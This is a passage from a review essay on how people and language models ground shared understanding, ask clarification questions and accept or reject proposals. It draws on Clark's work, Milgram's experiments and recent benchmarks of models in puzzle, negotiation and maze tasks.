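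Fernanda Ferreira and other psychologists use a similar phrase, "good-enough processing", to describe how a person can settle for a shallow or partly wrong interpretation of a sentence. This can happen to someone reading alone, whereas the grounding criterion is about when two people treat something as understood between them. Shallow interpretation might help explain why the students missed the switches, but a listener can interpret every word correctly and still need to ask which keys the speaker means.

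### When people ask

If people have a grounding criterion, they should ask more questions when they are less sure and when a mistake would be worse. Tsvilodub, Mulligan and colleagues tested both predictions with written scenarios in *Act or Clarify?* (2026). In one, a customer asks a bartender what drinks there are. The bar has either four or eight drinks, half cocktails and half soft drinks. The bartender either has no idea which kind the customer wants or is almost certain.

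With eight drinks, the 125 participants were more likely to ask what the customer wanted if they were unsure. With four, being unsure had no reliable effect on whether they asked, and they more often listed all the drinks instead.

Tsvilodub and colleagues explain this with expected regret, which is how much someone can expect to lose by acting now and not with full information. Say that naming the right kind of drink is worth 1, naming the wrong kind is worth 0, and listing everything is worth 1 − δ, where δ is the cost of a long answer. If ε is the chance that the customer wants the less likely kind, then naming the likelier kind loses ε on average, and listing everything always loses δ. The expected regret of the best available answer is whichever of the two is smaller. The researchers estimated both from the participants' choices:

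| Situation | ε | δ | Expected regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| eight drinks, unsure | 0.49 | 0.32 | 0.32 |
| eight drinks, almost certain | 0.17 | 0.32 | 0.17 |
| four drinks, unsure | 0.49 | 0.11 | 0.11 |
| four drinks, almost certain | 0.17 | 0.11 | 0.11 |

In their model, the chance of asking rises with expected regret and passes 50% when expected regret is about 0.18. Only the first situation has expected regret clearly above that level. This is a fairly precise version of the grounding criterion, because it combines how unsure someone is with how bad a mistake would be and compares the result with a threshold.

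A second experiment varied how much harm a mistake would do. In one scenario, a friend says "Get me a pot from the cabinet!" in a kitchen with one, two or three closed cabinets, and opening the wrong one does no harm. In another, a mistake would mean breaking down the wrong door with a sledgehammer. Participants rated from 0 to 100 how likely they were to ask for clarification and how likely they were to act straight away. Ratings for asking were about 20 points higher with two possibilities than with one, but a third made no further difference. Higher stakes raised ratings for asking by about 4.5 points and lowered ratings for acting straight away by 6.6.

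So people respond to the stakes, though less than to being unsure. The situations were imagined, however, so participants faced no real consequences. Tsvilodub and colleagues also didn't vary how much effort asking took, so the experiments don't show whether people accept sooner when another question would take more effort.

### Models that presume

Early chat models asked few questions. In *Grounding Gaps in Language Model Generations*, Shaikh, Gligorić and colleagues (2023) took 300 conversations between people, drawn from emotional support sessions, English lessons and appeals for charity donations. For each turn by the supporter, teacher or persuader, they gave GPT-3.5 the conversation so far and had it write the next message. They then counted clarification questions, follow-up questions and messages that only acknowledged what the other person had said. GPT-3.5's messages were 77.5%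 less likely than people's to contain one of these. In the support sessions, people asked for clarification in about 3% of their turns, while GPT-3.5 never did.

Preference training, in which developers show a model pairs of responses and train it towards the preferred one, may be part of the cause. In one widely used set of these pairs, 18.4% of the rejected responses contained a question, compared with 13.8% of the preferred ones. As Shaikh and colleagues trained a small model on these pairs, its grounding acts matched less and less closely the places where people used them, though it acknowledged things more often than before.

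When GPT-3.5 was prompted to clarify, follow up and acknowledge, follow-up questions rose from 11% of its messages to 42%, compared with 28% for people, but it still often asked them at different points than people did. The prompt mostly made GPT-3.5 ask more often, whereas someone with a grounding criterion would ask when something was unclear.

Shaikh, Mozannar and colleagues (2025), in *Navigating Rifts in Human-LLM Grounding*, looked at real conversations with OpenAI's models, taken from Bing Chat and a public collection called WildChat. For comparison, they used conversations in which a person played the assistant. They sorted what each side did into three groups. Some acts move the conversation on, such as acknowledging a remark or following it up. Others reduce the risk of a misunderstanding, and the rest deal with one that has already happened. The percentages are shares of that partner's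 turns:

| Act | With a model | With a human assistant |
|---|---|---|
| user clarifies | 6% | 3% |
| assistant clarifies | 2% | 2% |
| assistant gives more than the user asked for | 45% | 5% |
| user corrects a misunderstanding | 18% | 3% |
| user rewords a request | 5% | 4% |

The human assistants clarified just as rarely as the models did. Shaikh and colleagues emphasise that people clarified three times as often as models, but that figure compares users with assistants. The 18% of turns that users spent on corrections is stronger evidence of a problem, although the tasks also differed, so any comparison between the two columns is uncertain.

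Problems also tended to come in runs. In WildChat, 12% of users' opening turns dealt with a misunderstanding, but after one such turn, the chance that the next did too was 30%. A model's early wrong assumption may have affected later turns. Some requests are also harder than others, which would produce the same pattern.

The long answers may be a substitute for asking what the user wants. A model that isn't sure can cover several possibilities. If writing takes the model almost no effort, its δ is close to zero and it has little reason to ask. But the user still has to read the answer and find the relevant part, so not asking could save the model effort while increasing the total effort for both.

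To test whether models ask questions at the right times, Shaikh and colleagues built a benchmark called RIFTS from 1,740 opening requests in WildChat. They trained a model to predict from the request alone whether the user would later have to clarify, correct or follow up. A chatbot scored a point for asking a suitable question when the prediction called for one, or for not asking when it didn't. Seven models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, averaged 23%, below the 33% that random choices would score. They were right 96% of the time when no question was needed and 2% of the time when one was, so they acted almost as if every request were clear. A small Llama model reached 54% when the researchers used the predictions to tell it when to ask.

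Some of the requests in RIFTS, such as "I need to remove a heart," clearly need a clarification question. Others are more debatable. The correct response in RIFTS to "What causes tailbone pain?" is a clarification question, but a general answer would be useful, and the user could easily add details afterwards. By Clark's standard, whether to ask depends partly on how hard it would be to fix a wrong guess, which the benchmark doesn't measure.

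### Mistaking what could be shared for what is

A model might also fail to ask because it can't tell that anything is unsettled. Li, Gatt and Poesio (2026), in *Seeing Is Not Sharing*, tested this with the Map Task, the same recorded conversations about routes that Davies used. One map might show two parked vans and the other only one, so that both partners can talk about "the parked van" and mean different vans. The researchers gave a model the conversation with one phrase marked and asked whether both partners currently had the same landmark in mind. The table shows how often Qwen3-VL-8B, a small open model, was right:

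| What was true | Number of phrases | No maps | Both maps | Follower's map only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| both had the same landmark in mind | 9,435 | 59% | 82% | 87% |
| they hadn't settled it yet | 3,403 | 69% | 52% | 42% |
| they had different landmarks in mind | 239 | 47% | 46% | 26% |

With both maps, the model's overall accuracy rose from 61% to 74%, but it more often treated an unsettled phrase as settled. Written lists of the landmarks had much the same effect as pictures, but blank images didn't, so the cause was knowing what was on the maps. Li and colleagues conclude that the model mistook landmarks the partners could have agreed on for ones they had.

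With both maps, the model answered "the same" for 73% of the phrases, close to the true share of 72%, but it was wrong about which phrases the partners had settled. The pattern varied between models. Maps made the 4-billion-parameter version of Qwen3-VL less likely to answer that the partners agreed, and Gemma-3-12B rarely gave that answer with or without maps. All of these models were small, and they only overheard the conversation, so they couldn't ask a question that might have shown whether the partners agreed.

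### Whether models ask when they should

Poelitz, Doshi-Velez and Lindley (2026), in *A Benchmark to Assess Common Ground in Human-AI Collaboration*, paired 40 people with GPT-4.1 on a puzzle task in which the model could ask questions. In each pair, a helper could see a target pattern of four pieces, and a worker had to build it by choosing from 24 pieces, many of which looked alike. For half the pairs, the helper could also see the worker's board.

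When the helper couldn't see the board, the pairs asked and checked less, though they should have done so more because they had only words to go on. GPT-4.1 as worker asked for clarification less often, its human helpers made fewer corrections, and the pairs completed fewer puzzles correctly. The helpers couldn't correct mistakes they couldn't see, and GPT-4.1's messages rarely gave them a reason to suspect any. When GPT-4.1 was the helper and a person asked "is that right?", it replied that it couldn't see the person's progress and went straight on to the next piece.

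In *Referential Uncertainty in Human-AI Collaboration*, Poelitz, Doshi-Velez and Lindley (2026) then replayed individual turns from these games with GPT-4.1, GPT-5 and GPT-5.5 as the worker. When given pictures of the pieces, GPT-5 asked for clarification on 16.7% of turns, GPT-5.5 on 6.2% and GPT-4.1 on 3.5%. GPT-5.5 asked less often than GPT-5 partly because it was better at the task, but it still got a third of the pieces it placed wrong.

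The researchers then made the task harder in two ways. First, they reworded the instructions in steps, from very specific to vague. At each step, GPT-5 and GPT-5.5 became about 24 percentage points less likely to place a piece, and GPT-4.1 about nine points. Then they kept the instructions the same and added more pieces that resembled the right one. Accuracy fell by 12 to 25 points per step, but when given pictures, the models placed a piece about as often as before.

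The models held back when the words were vague, but not when clear words fit more than one item on the board. "The pink spiral" is a good description if there is only one pink spiral. If there are two, a worker who can see both is in the best position to ask which one the helper means.

The models' confidence also seemed not to reflect this kind of ambiguity. Poelitz and colleagues had them estimate how likely each piece was to be the intended one. With look-alikes on the board, a model that was uncertain between two similar pieces should have divided its confidence between them. In many cases, its top choice moved to one of the look-alikes instead, with almost as much confidence as before. No threshold for asking would help much if the model's confidence stays high when it might be wrong.

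There is some evidence that GPT-5 asked when it was useful. It asked on 22% of the turns where the worker in the original game had placed the wrong piece, and on 11% where the piece was right. With written descriptions instead of pictures, the rates were 29% and 27%, a difference that could be chance. Ali, Sieker and colleagues (2026), in *Reference Games as a Testbed for the Alignment of Model Uncertainty*, explicitly instructed three models to request clarification when uncertain, and found that they often failed to do so appropriately even in simple games.

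None of these experiments varied the stakes. A wrong puzzle piece did the same harm on every turn, so we can't tell from the results whether a model would ask more clarifying questions before doing something dangerous. RIFTS includes requests as different as a football prediction and the removal of a heart, but the models asked clarifying questions so rarely that the stakes could have made little difference to how often they asked.

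The lack of stakes also matters for how developers might fix the problem. İnan, Alikhani and Sicilia (2026), in *Dialogue is the Plan*, describe two AI agents that agree to schedule a meeting for 2 PM without establishing the time zone. They propose that an agent should ask once its uncertainty about a partner's intentions passes a threshold. If the threshold depended only on uncertainty, an equally unsure agent would be as likely to ask which cabinet to open as which door to break down. They also want designers to give clarification a measurable value that an agent can weigh against acting, and that value could include the harm a mistake would cause.

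### What people accept from a model

Models can assume too much and confirm too much at the same time. In the conversation logs, they acknowledged requests more often than people did but rarely checked what the requests meant, and in the basket game, AI matchers routinely repeated whole descriptions. In the puzzle task, GPT-4.1 often repeated the helper's words when it confirmed a move. If there are two pink spirals and the helper asks for "the pink spiral," the reply "I've placed the pink spiral" doesn't show which one the worker chose.

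Poelitz and colleagues tested how people respond to such messages. They showed 210 participants recorded moves from the helper's point of view and asked what they would do next. The researchers changed the worker's message or let the participant see the board:

| What the participant saw | Accepted correct moves | Accepted wrong moves |
|---|---|---|
| the original message | 79% | 78% |
| the message and a precise description of the piece | 79% | 57% |
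| the same, with doubt expressed on about half the wrong moves | 74% | 36% |
| the same, with doubt expressed when the model reported being unsure | 60% | 50% |
| the original message and the board | 65% | 30% |

With the original messages, participants were as likely to accept a bad move as a good one, so they would fail the first mark of satisficing. But they had no way to tell the two apart. When the message described the piece in new words, they rejected more of the wrong moves and kept accepting the correct ones, so they did have a standard but couldn't apply it to the original messages. However, they were judging recordings, and a wrong answer had no effect on the game.

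Expressing doubt helped most when the researchers, who knew the right answers, chose where to put it. When they used GPT-4.1's reported uncertainty instead, people accepted slightly fewer wrong moves than with the description alone, but they also rejected many more correct ones. The model's uncertainty was a poor guide to its mistakes. Across the three models, uncertainty was higher for a randomly chosen wrong move than for a randomly chosen correct one only 55% to 66% of the time, when chance would give 50%. People who took the uncertainty seriously therefore spent much of their effort checking correct moves.

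## When people accept the first proposal

In the 2006 chapter about Ann and Burton's TV stand, Clark examined how partners get from understanding a proposal to agreeing to it. Ann and Burton spent about 15 minutes assembling the stand, agreeing as they went on which pieces to join, who would hold them and who would attach them. They mostly did this in pairs of moves, a proposal followed by an uptake. Clark defines a proposal as any signal that raises the possibility of a joint action or joint position, and the uptake as the partner's response.

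### Proposal and uptake

Clark gives an example of each of the partner's four options. All but the rejection come from the recording of the TV stand:

| Uptake | Proposal | Response |
|---|---|---|
| accept | Ann asks if they should put in the crossbar | Burton says "Yeah" and that they can do that |
| alter | Burton asks if a peg is big enough | Ann guesses that it must be, because there is no other side for it to come out of, and Burton says "M-hm" |
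| reject | Betty asks Cathy if they are covered against a break-in | Cathy says "Um" and that she honestly doesn't know |
| disregard | Ann asks if the rollers snap in | Burton carries on in silence |

Simon's house seller could only accept an offer or wait for another, but Ann could change what Burton was proposing, and they reached a joint conclusion about the peg. Clark likewise treats Beth's answer to Arthur about modern poets as completing Arthur's project in a slightly different form.

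A partner can also delay the choice by asking a question. *Clarification Requests at the Level of Uptake* discusses questions people ask after understanding a proposal but before fully taking it up. If Burton suggested doing the top piece next and Ann asked whether the sides were firm enough yet, she would have understood him but not yet agreed.

Two turns, a proposal and an acceptance, are enough to commit both partners. Ann can drop a private plan to go for coffee at noon without affecting anyone, but if she and Burton agree to meet, whoever fails to turn up wastes the other's time. Each has committed to going on condition that the other does, and Clark calls these two commitments together a joint commitment. Ann and Burton made a joint commitment when she said "Okay" to doing the top piece next. Because Burton was already holding the piece, her "Okay" also settled who would take the lead.

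Bangerter and Clark (2003), in *Navigating joint projects with dialogue*, argue that people tend to say "okay" or "all right" when they enter or leave a joint project, and "uh-huh", "m-hm" or "yeah" when they continue within one. Their evidence comes from eight collections of conversations totalling about 3.5 million words. The wording only suggests what a reply does, though, since Burton agreed to the crossbar with a "Yeah".

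### Why refusing gets harder

Commitments build up as the work goes on. Ann and Burton agreed to build the stand, then to attach the crosspiece to a side, then to put pegs into that side. Clark compares these agreements to stacked sheets of paper. If Ann objected to putting in the pegs and got Burton to do it, the agreements lower in the stack would still hold. If she just stopped, she would let him down on the pegs and the steps that depended on them. Clark also compares partners to two porters carrying someone in a sedan chair, who can't safely put it down unless they do it together.

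*A Simple Theory of Acting Together* makes a similar philosophical claim, that people need each other's agreement to leave a joint activity early. Philosophers disagree about whether joint action always involves this kind of commitment, as *Intuitions about joint commitment* explains. But even without such a commitment, refusal has a downside whenever partners expect each other to carry on.

One risk is overcommitment, when people find it hard to renegotiate what they have already agreed to. Clark's main example is Stanley Milgram's experiments on obedience in the 1960s. Participants acting as teachers had to give a learner a stronger electric shock after each wrong answer, up to 450 volts. The learner was an accomplice, and the shocks weren't real. In one version, 62% of participants gave the maximum shock, although the psychiatrists, students and other adults whom Milgram asked had predicted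 that nobody would. By Clark's count, a teacher about to shock the learner over the 14th word pair has already acted on 99 joint commitments, and refusing would mean breaking off the whole experiment. One man who refused at 255 volts still apologised.

Milgram explained the results as obedience to authority, while Clark emphasises how the experimenter and the participants negotiated. When the experimenter gave instructions only by telephone, 20% of participants gave the maximum shock, compared with 65% in the standard version. Clark suggests that they negotiated less by telephone, but the experimenter was also no longer in the room, which could have weakened his authority. Clark also cites Modigliani and Rochat, who analysed transcripts and found that participants who questioned or objected early were more likely to stop early. This fits the idea that refusing is easier before people have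 made many commitments, although the early objectors may have been more troubled from the start.

If Clark is right, the pressure to agree should be weaker at the start of a task than later. Stacking is a poor explanation for why someone accepts the first proposal, though it can help explain why they accept the fourteenth.

### What Clark says about first proposals

The 2006 chapter doesn't claim that people take the first proposal, or the first one that is good enough. Clark comes closest when he says that partners negotiate "mutually satisfactory" commitments. Simon also used the word "satisfactory", but partners may go through one proposal or several before they reach a plan that satisfies them both. They can also reach a commitment without anyone proposing it. For example, after Ann had put in one peg, she and Burton both assumed that she would put in the next.

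In *Using language*, Clark extends grounding to joint projects, but the standard concerns how clear a proposal is, and a clear proposal can still be a bad idea. In a later chapter, on requests and the transfer of goods, Clark distinguishes proposing a joint project from jointly committing to it, which also requires both partners to be willing. Clark and Wilkes-Gibbs come closer to a rule about first offers. They think partners prefer a simple phrase that needs no further work, but their rule covers phrases such as "the ice skater", not plans.

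Di Eugenio, Jordan and colleagues (2000) drew on both Clark and Simon in *The agreement process*. Pairs of students furnished two rooms by typing messages to each other. Each student had a private budget and list of furniture, and the pair earned points for things like matching colours and spending all their money. Di Eugenio and colleagues noted that one partner might settle for the first reasonably good solution while the other wanted to look for a better score, and cited Simon for the idea that the two would have different standards. They gave this as a reason why partners might need to negotiate, but didn't measure how often it happened. The claim that people take the first good-enough proposal is therefore an inference from combining the two theories.

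### When taking the first proposal makes sense

Whether to accept the first proposal depends on how much effort another would take. Suppose a proposal's value can be anything from 0 to 1, with every value equally likely, and each proposal, including the first, takes effort *k*, measured on the same scale. The partners know this and can ask for as many proposals as they like. The best rule is to accept any proposal whose value is above a threshold, *r*.

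To find the threshold, imagine a proposal worth exactly *r*. The next one has a 1 − *r* chance of being better, and if it is better, the average improvement is (1 − *r*)/2. Multiplying these gives the expected gain from hearing one more proposal. At the best threshold, that gain equals the cost:

(1 − *r*)² / 2 = *k*

When *k* is 0.02, *r* is 0.8, so the first proposal is good enough 20% of the time. When *k* is 0.18, *r* falls to 0.4 and the first proposal is good enough 60% of the time. The table compares this rule with a fixed standard of 0.6 and with always taking the first proposal. The net value is the average value of the accepted proposal minus *k* times the average number of proposals heard.

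| Rule | First proposal taken, *k* = 0.02 | Net value, *k* = 0.02 | First proposal taken, *k* = 0.18 | Net value, *k* = 0.18 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| best threshold | 20% | 0.80 | 60% | 0.40 |
| fixed standard of 0.6 | 40% | 0.75 | 40% | 0.35 |
| always take the first | 100% | 0.48 | 100% | 0.32 |

For example, with a threshold of 0.8, an accepted proposal is worth 0.9 on average. Finding one takes an average of five proposals, which together subtract 0.1 and leave a net value of 0.8.

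Always taking the first proposal loses a lot of value when making another takes little effort, but only 0.08 when it takes a lot. It becomes the best policy once *k* reaches 0.5, when the effort of making another proposal equals the value of an average one. The fixed standard does nearly as well as the best threshold at both levels of effort, and nobody has to calculate *r* to use it. This is a point in favour of satisficing, provided the standard is roughly right.

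If the next proposal would take more work than before, the calculated threshold falls immediately, but the fixed standard does not change. A satisficer with an adjustable aspiration level would lower it after a run of poor proposals, but not merely on learning that the next one would take more work.

Raising the stakes instead raises the calculated threshold. If every proposal became nine times as valuable and *k* stayed at 0.18, that would be the same as dividing *k* by nine, to 0.02. The threshold would rise from 40% to 80% of the highest possible value. A satisficer who still wanted 60% of the highest value would take the first proposal just as often as before.

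A listener's threshold would also change if she took her partner's effort into account. Suppose both partners get the full value of whatever they choose, and the effort of each proposal subtracts 0.02 from the listener's gain and 0.14 from the proposer's. A listener who counts only her own effort should reject any proposal worth less than 0.8. If she gives her partner's gains and effort the same weight as her own, she should use their average effort of 0.08, which lowers the threshold to 0.6. She would then accept the first proposal 40% of the time instead of 20%.

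Refusing a proposal can also cause embarrassment or undo earlier agreements. If these effects raised the total penalty for refusing from 0.02 to 0.18, even a careful maximiser would accept three times as many first proposals. A high acceptance rate is therefore weak evidence of low standards. The example also assumes that proposals are independent, but a partner can often use an objection to make a better proposal, which is a reason to hold out longer.

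### Groups that settle on a solution

Groups seem to settle on a solution once it reaches a threshold, but this may be a threshold of support rather than quality. *Assets and Liabilities in Group Problem Solving* (Maier, 1967) summarises research that Hoffman and Maier published in 1964 on leaderless groups of three or four people. The researchers scored each solution a group discussed by subtracting the number of critical comments from the number of favourable ones. About 85% of the time, the group adopted the first solution to reach a score of 15, whatever its quality. Better solutions suggested after that had little chance of serious consideration.

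The first solution to reach 15 isn't always the first one proposed. A solution with 20 favourable comments and five critical ones would reach 15, while an earlier one with 10 favourable comments and no criticism would not. A high score also doesn't mean that most of the group is in favour, because a few talkative members can make most of the comments.

The critical score didn't vary much with the problem or the exact size of the group, which makes it look more like a fixed standard than a calculated one. But if the score was unrelated to quality, as Maier says, the groups don't show the first mark of satisficing, which is rejecting poor options. Support still matters, because, as Maier points out, a weaker solution that people accept can work better than a stronger one that they don't.

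The score might also reflect a decision more than it causes one. People presumably say more in favour of a solution as they begin to agree with it, so the group may have nearly decided by the time the score reaches 15. *Individual and Group in Group Problem Solving* compared this model with more individually oriented ones in 42 decision-making groups and found that the group model consistently explained more. The group's total is therefore a useful predictor, but this result doesn't show whether reaching the threshold causes a group to stop looking.

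Maier also describes experiments in which untrained leaders had to get a second solution from their groups. The second tended to be better than the first. If the groups had applied the same standard to similar ideas both times, the two solutions should have been equally good on average. Maier's explanation is that whoever had dominated the first discussion had already won the argument and stopped dominating. The extra time could also have helped. We can't tell whether the groups stopped too soon the first time, because that depends on how much effort the second discussion took.

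The effort of continuing does seem to matter in some meetings. Maier mentions groups that get bored or tired and agree on something just so that they can leave. This fits the third mark of satisficing, although Maier reports it as an observation, without measurements.

### Quick yeses and slow noes

Conversation analysts, who study recordings of talk, describe agreement as the "preferred" response to many remarks. The term describes a pattern in how people reply, so someone can give a preferred response without wanting to. Stevanovic (2012), in *Establishing joint decisions in a dyad*, builds on work by Pomerantz and by Houtkoop, who found that people tend to accept a proposal immediately but often delay a refusal. Houtkoop regarded the delay as the basic way of turning a proposal down. Cathy's reply about the break-in fits this pattern, since she began with "Um" and gave a reason for not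 answering.

A sample of only quick replies would therefore overstate how often people accept proposals. Suppose people accept 60 out of 100 proposals, and that 50 of the acceptances but only five of the refusals come immediately. About 91% of the immediate replies would be acceptances, compared with 60% of all replies.

Stevanovic also shows that a quick yes doesn't always make a joint decision. The study used about ten hours of video from 15 planning meetings in the Evangelical Lutheran Church in Finland, where pastors and cantors, who are in charge of the music, chose hymns and planned services. Stevanovic collected 297 sequences that began with a proposal. Stevanovic treats a proposal as a joint decision once its recipient has found out what it involves (access), shown that they think it is a good idea (agreement) and committed to acting on it (commitment).

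People can accept a proposal quickly and still evaluate it first. In one meeting, a pastor suggested hymn 33. The cantor turned to it in her hymnal, said she had been looking at the same one, and then said they should take it. They had also considered and turned down several other hymns, so they weren't simply taking the first suggestion.

In another meeting, a cantor suggested starting the service with two verses of a choir song instead of the organ prelude. The pastor said "yea" twice, checked where the song would go and wrote down its title. The cantor then asked if she knew what the song was. She had agreed without finding out, and they moved on only after he had explained its origins at some length.

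Agreement can be missing too. One cantor wanted to drop the closing hymn so that a service wouldn't last more than an hour. The pastor said they should leave it out and deleted it from the list on her computer, but she never said it was a good idea. The cantor kept returning to the subject and explained again that dropping the hymn would keep the service from getting longer. Stevanovic calls outcomes like these unilateral decisions, because the person who receives the proposal treats the choice as the proposer's. In both cases, going along with the proposal took the listener little effort but left the proposer with more to do, so a quick yes can save the listener effort without reducing the pair's total.

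People also turned down proposals without saying no. When one cantor began singing a hymn she wanted to suggest, the pastor asked what it was, recognised it and then started complaining about a different section of the hymnal. Stevanovic calls this a non-decision. The pastor didn't have to refuse openly, because asking about the hymn was a reasonable response. The cantor tried to return to the hymn a few times, then gave up.

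Another pair got further with a hymn that the cantor had praised. The pastor asked how the tune went, and said that it was well known and that people hadn't sung it too often. According to Stevanovic, these were two of the most common criteria for choosing hymns in the recordings. Yet the pastor never suggested using the hymn, and the cantor eventually changed the subject. If the pastor had been satisficing with only those criteria, he would have accepted it. He may have had other criteria, or he may have been politely turning the hymn down.

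Stevanovic's analysis is a close reading of selected exchanges and doesn't report how many of the 297 proposals ended in each way, so it can't show how often people accept a first proposal. Di Eugenio and colleagues reached a compatible conclusion from typed conversations, finding it more useful to follow each partner's commitment over several turns than to label individual replies as acceptances or rejections.

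Their furniture task also shows people holding out for something better after they seem to have agreed. In one conversation, one partner listed the green sofa, green table and two green chairs the pair had bought. The other, who had two red chairs for the same price and thought green looked ugly with red, asked to change the green ones. Di Eugenio and colleagues varied the budgets and prices. Their untested impression was that when the main goals were hard to reach, pairs went back to look for a better solution, changed their goals or did both. Changing the goals is close to lowering an aspiration level, which Simon would have expected people to do.

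## Whether models settle on early proposals in shared tasks

Knowing the best plan a pair could have made makes it easier to tell whether they settled too soon. Yao, Zou and Hawkins (2026, *Talk is Cheap, Communication is Hard*) built a negotiation game in which a program can calculate that plan, and had pairs of language models play it. The pairs often failed to find it. Yao and colleagues think this is partly because models accept a "good enough" first proposal, a habit they connect with Clark's principle of least collaborative effort. Most other experiments on shared tasks measure only how well the pairs did, so we have to infer early acceptance from poor results.

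### A game with a known best plan

Two agents buy from a shared pool of 10 wood, 10 stone and 6 gold. Each has $18 to spend and three private projects, which turn certain combinations of resources into points. In each of four rounds, both agents can send up to five messages each before they submit their purchases at the same time. If their combined orders for any resource exceed what the pool holds, neither earns anything in that round.

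In one scenario, the first agent earns 9 points for every 3 stone, and the second earns 9 points for every 3 stone and 1 wood. Either could earn 27 points with nine stone. The best joint plan gives one of them nine stone while the other earns 2 points from gold projects, for a total of 29. If they split the stone 6–4, they earn 18 + 9 = 27 points. If they split it evenly, they earn at most 22, because with five stone each agent can earn the 9 points only once, and only the second agent can use the two stone left over.

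In a recorded game that appears to use this scenario, one agent proposed taking six stone and leaving four. Its partner proposed the reverse. The first agent then suggested five each, and the partner agreed. Either of the first two proposals would have earned the pair more, so they lost points by turning down the first one.

Yao and colleagues used only scenarios that every model could solve alone, at the first attempt, when it could see both sets of projects. They varied how far the partners' goals conflicted and ran 720 games. The table shows how often each pair reached the best joint plan:

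| Pair | Strong conflict | Some conflict | Compatible goals |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini with itself | 38% | 66% | 87% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 with itself | 28% | 53% | 79% |
| Qwen 3.5 Flash with itself | 33% | 44% | 44% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 mini | 34% | 66% | 91% |
| GPT-5 mini and Qwen 3.5 Flash | 32% | 58% | 69% |
| Qwen 3.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 22% | 43% | 53% |

The pairs found the best plan in at least one round in 82% of games, and exchanging messages helped a lot. When goals conflicted strongly, copies of the same model earned 63% of the best joint reward with messages and 18% without.

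The instructions also told each agent to maximise its own reward, not the pair's, so an agent that refuses to earn 2 points so that its partner can earn 27 is following them. But they don't explain why agents fell short when their goals were compatible, and even selfish partners could have earned more by taking turns. If the agents in the stone scenario alternated over four rounds, they would earn 58 points each, compared with 36 and 52 if they split the stone evenly every time. But in games where the projects stayed the same, the higher earner changed from one round to the next only 16% of the time.

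### Keeping a plan and accepting a partner's

When a pair had the same projects again, it repeated its previous purchases after 55% of the rounds in which it had stayed within the supply, but after only 0.6% of those in which it had asked for too much. This resembles Simon's two-valued scale with a very low standard, on which any round within the supply is satisfactory. In 339 rounds the pair had stayed within the supply but missed the best plan, and it repeated the same purchases after 29% of them. Yao and colleagues call this "stubborn anchoring", where anchoring means letting an early plan or number pull later decisions towards it. However, the agents didn't see the best possible score until the game was over, so they may not have known they could do better.

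The repetition figures don't show whether an agent readily accepts its partner's proposals or is attached to its own plan, because they record only that neither partner's purchases changed. Suppose an agent opens with a 6–4 split, the pair uses it, and the agent proposes it again in the next round. If the partner then suggested something better, an agent that readily accepts proposals would agree, while one attached to its own plan would refuse.

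Yao and colleagues measured acceptance of first proposals separately. They looked for messages in which one agent told its partner what to buy, then checked whether the partner bought exactly that. Such proposals appeared in 13% of rounds, usually in the first message, before the agents had exchanged any information. All three models followed fewer than half of them: Claude Sonnet 4.5 followed 44%, Qwen 3.5 Flash 32% and GPT-5 mini 21%.

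It is also unclear whether following these proposals did any harm. In the opening rounds of games with fixed projects, partners followed 20% of them. About 60% of those led to the best joint plan, while pairs reached the best plan in about 52% of all rounds. In games where the projects changed every round, only about 40% of the accepted proposals led to the best plan.

These figures can't show whether acceptance depended on quality, which is the first mark of satisficing. If 60 of 100 first proposals were good, an agent that accepted a random fifth of them would accept 12 good ones and eight bad ones, much like the observed result. If only 30 were good, an agent that accepted 40% of the good ones and 12% of the bad ones would also accept 12 good and about eight bad, even though it, unlike the first agent, was applying a fairly strict standard. To distinguish the two, we would need to know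 how good the rejected proposals were.

The length of the conversations is a reason to doubt that the models were saving effort. An agent that accepts a proposal to avoid further discussion should then stop discussing it. But Claude Sonnet 4.5, which followed the most proposals, was also the most likely to use all of its turns, while GPT-5 mini followed the fewest and often finished early.

Agents didn't always keep to an agreement, either. In one game, an agent proposed taking 2 stone and 8 wood and leaving its partner 8 stone and 2 wood. The partner accepted, but the proposer then worked out its purchases from scratch and bought all 10 wood, so neither agent earned anything. Yao and colleagues used another model to label the conversations, and it marked broken commitments in 42% of the rounds that exceeded the supply. A "yes" in the chat is therefore weak evidence that a model has committed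 to a plan, and purchases that match the plan are better evidence.

### What more information changed

Yao and colleagues also ran 120 games in which Qwen 3.5 Flash and GPT-5 mini could see each other's projects from the start:

| Measure | Projects private | Projects visible |
|---|---|---|
| rounds that exceeded the supply | 12.3% | 8.1% |
| share of the best joint reward earned | 79.6% | 85.3% |
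| rounds that reached the best joint plan | 52.9% | 50.0% |
| rounds with an equal split that missed the best plan | 5.0% | 1.7% |
| poor plans repeated unchanged | 23.1% | 46.7% |

Most of the bad equal splits disappeared, so pairs seem to have used them to cope with missing information. But these splits were not the main problem, since they occurred in 6% of rounds across the 720 original games, while pairs missed the best plan in about 48%.

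The agents repeated poor plans twice as often. If they had been weighing the effort of further talk against its likely benefit, they should have become more willing to reopen a poor plan, since a better one was now easier to find. A fixed low standard would fit the result better, but so would attachment to whatever the pair had done first.

Prompts had mixed effects. When Qwen 3.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.5 had strongly conflicting goals, telling them to share project details raised the rate of best plans from 21% to 29%, while telling them to think about the other agent's goals lowered it to 16%. The sharing instruction was tested in only 20 games, so neither effect is very reliable.

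### Letting the stronger partner lead

Davidson, Fourney and colleagues (2026) removed the conflict of interest in *The Collaboration Gap*. They had 32 models solve small mazes, first alone and then with a copy of themselves. In pairs, each agent's map hid about half of the squares, but the two maps together showed the whole maze. Both agents had to agree on each move. The score was the share of the distance to the goal covered, so a pair that stopped two steps short on an eight-step route scored 0.75.

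Nearly every model did worse working with a copy of itself than working alone with both half-maps. OpenAI's o3 scored 0.88 with a copy, and the smaller GPT-4.1-mini scored 0.39. When the two worked together, they scored 0.77 if o3 spoke first and 0.62 if GPT-4.1-mini did.

The opening messages help explain the difference. In one example, o3 began by listing every square it could see with its row and column, stating where the numbering started, and asking about particular hidden squares. GPT-4.1-mini began another maze with "Let's start by moving right", without setting up a way to refer to squares. o3 agreed, and the pair chose one step at a time. Without an agreed system, partners can easily misunderstand each other. For example, two copies of Grok 3 went wrong because one gave the row first and the other the column.

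A single opening message from o3 substantially improved the results of two copies of GPT-4.1-mini. Since o3 could see only half the map at that point, it can't have given them the route. Replacing one of the weaker models with o3 later helped less, especially after the two had a long exchange.

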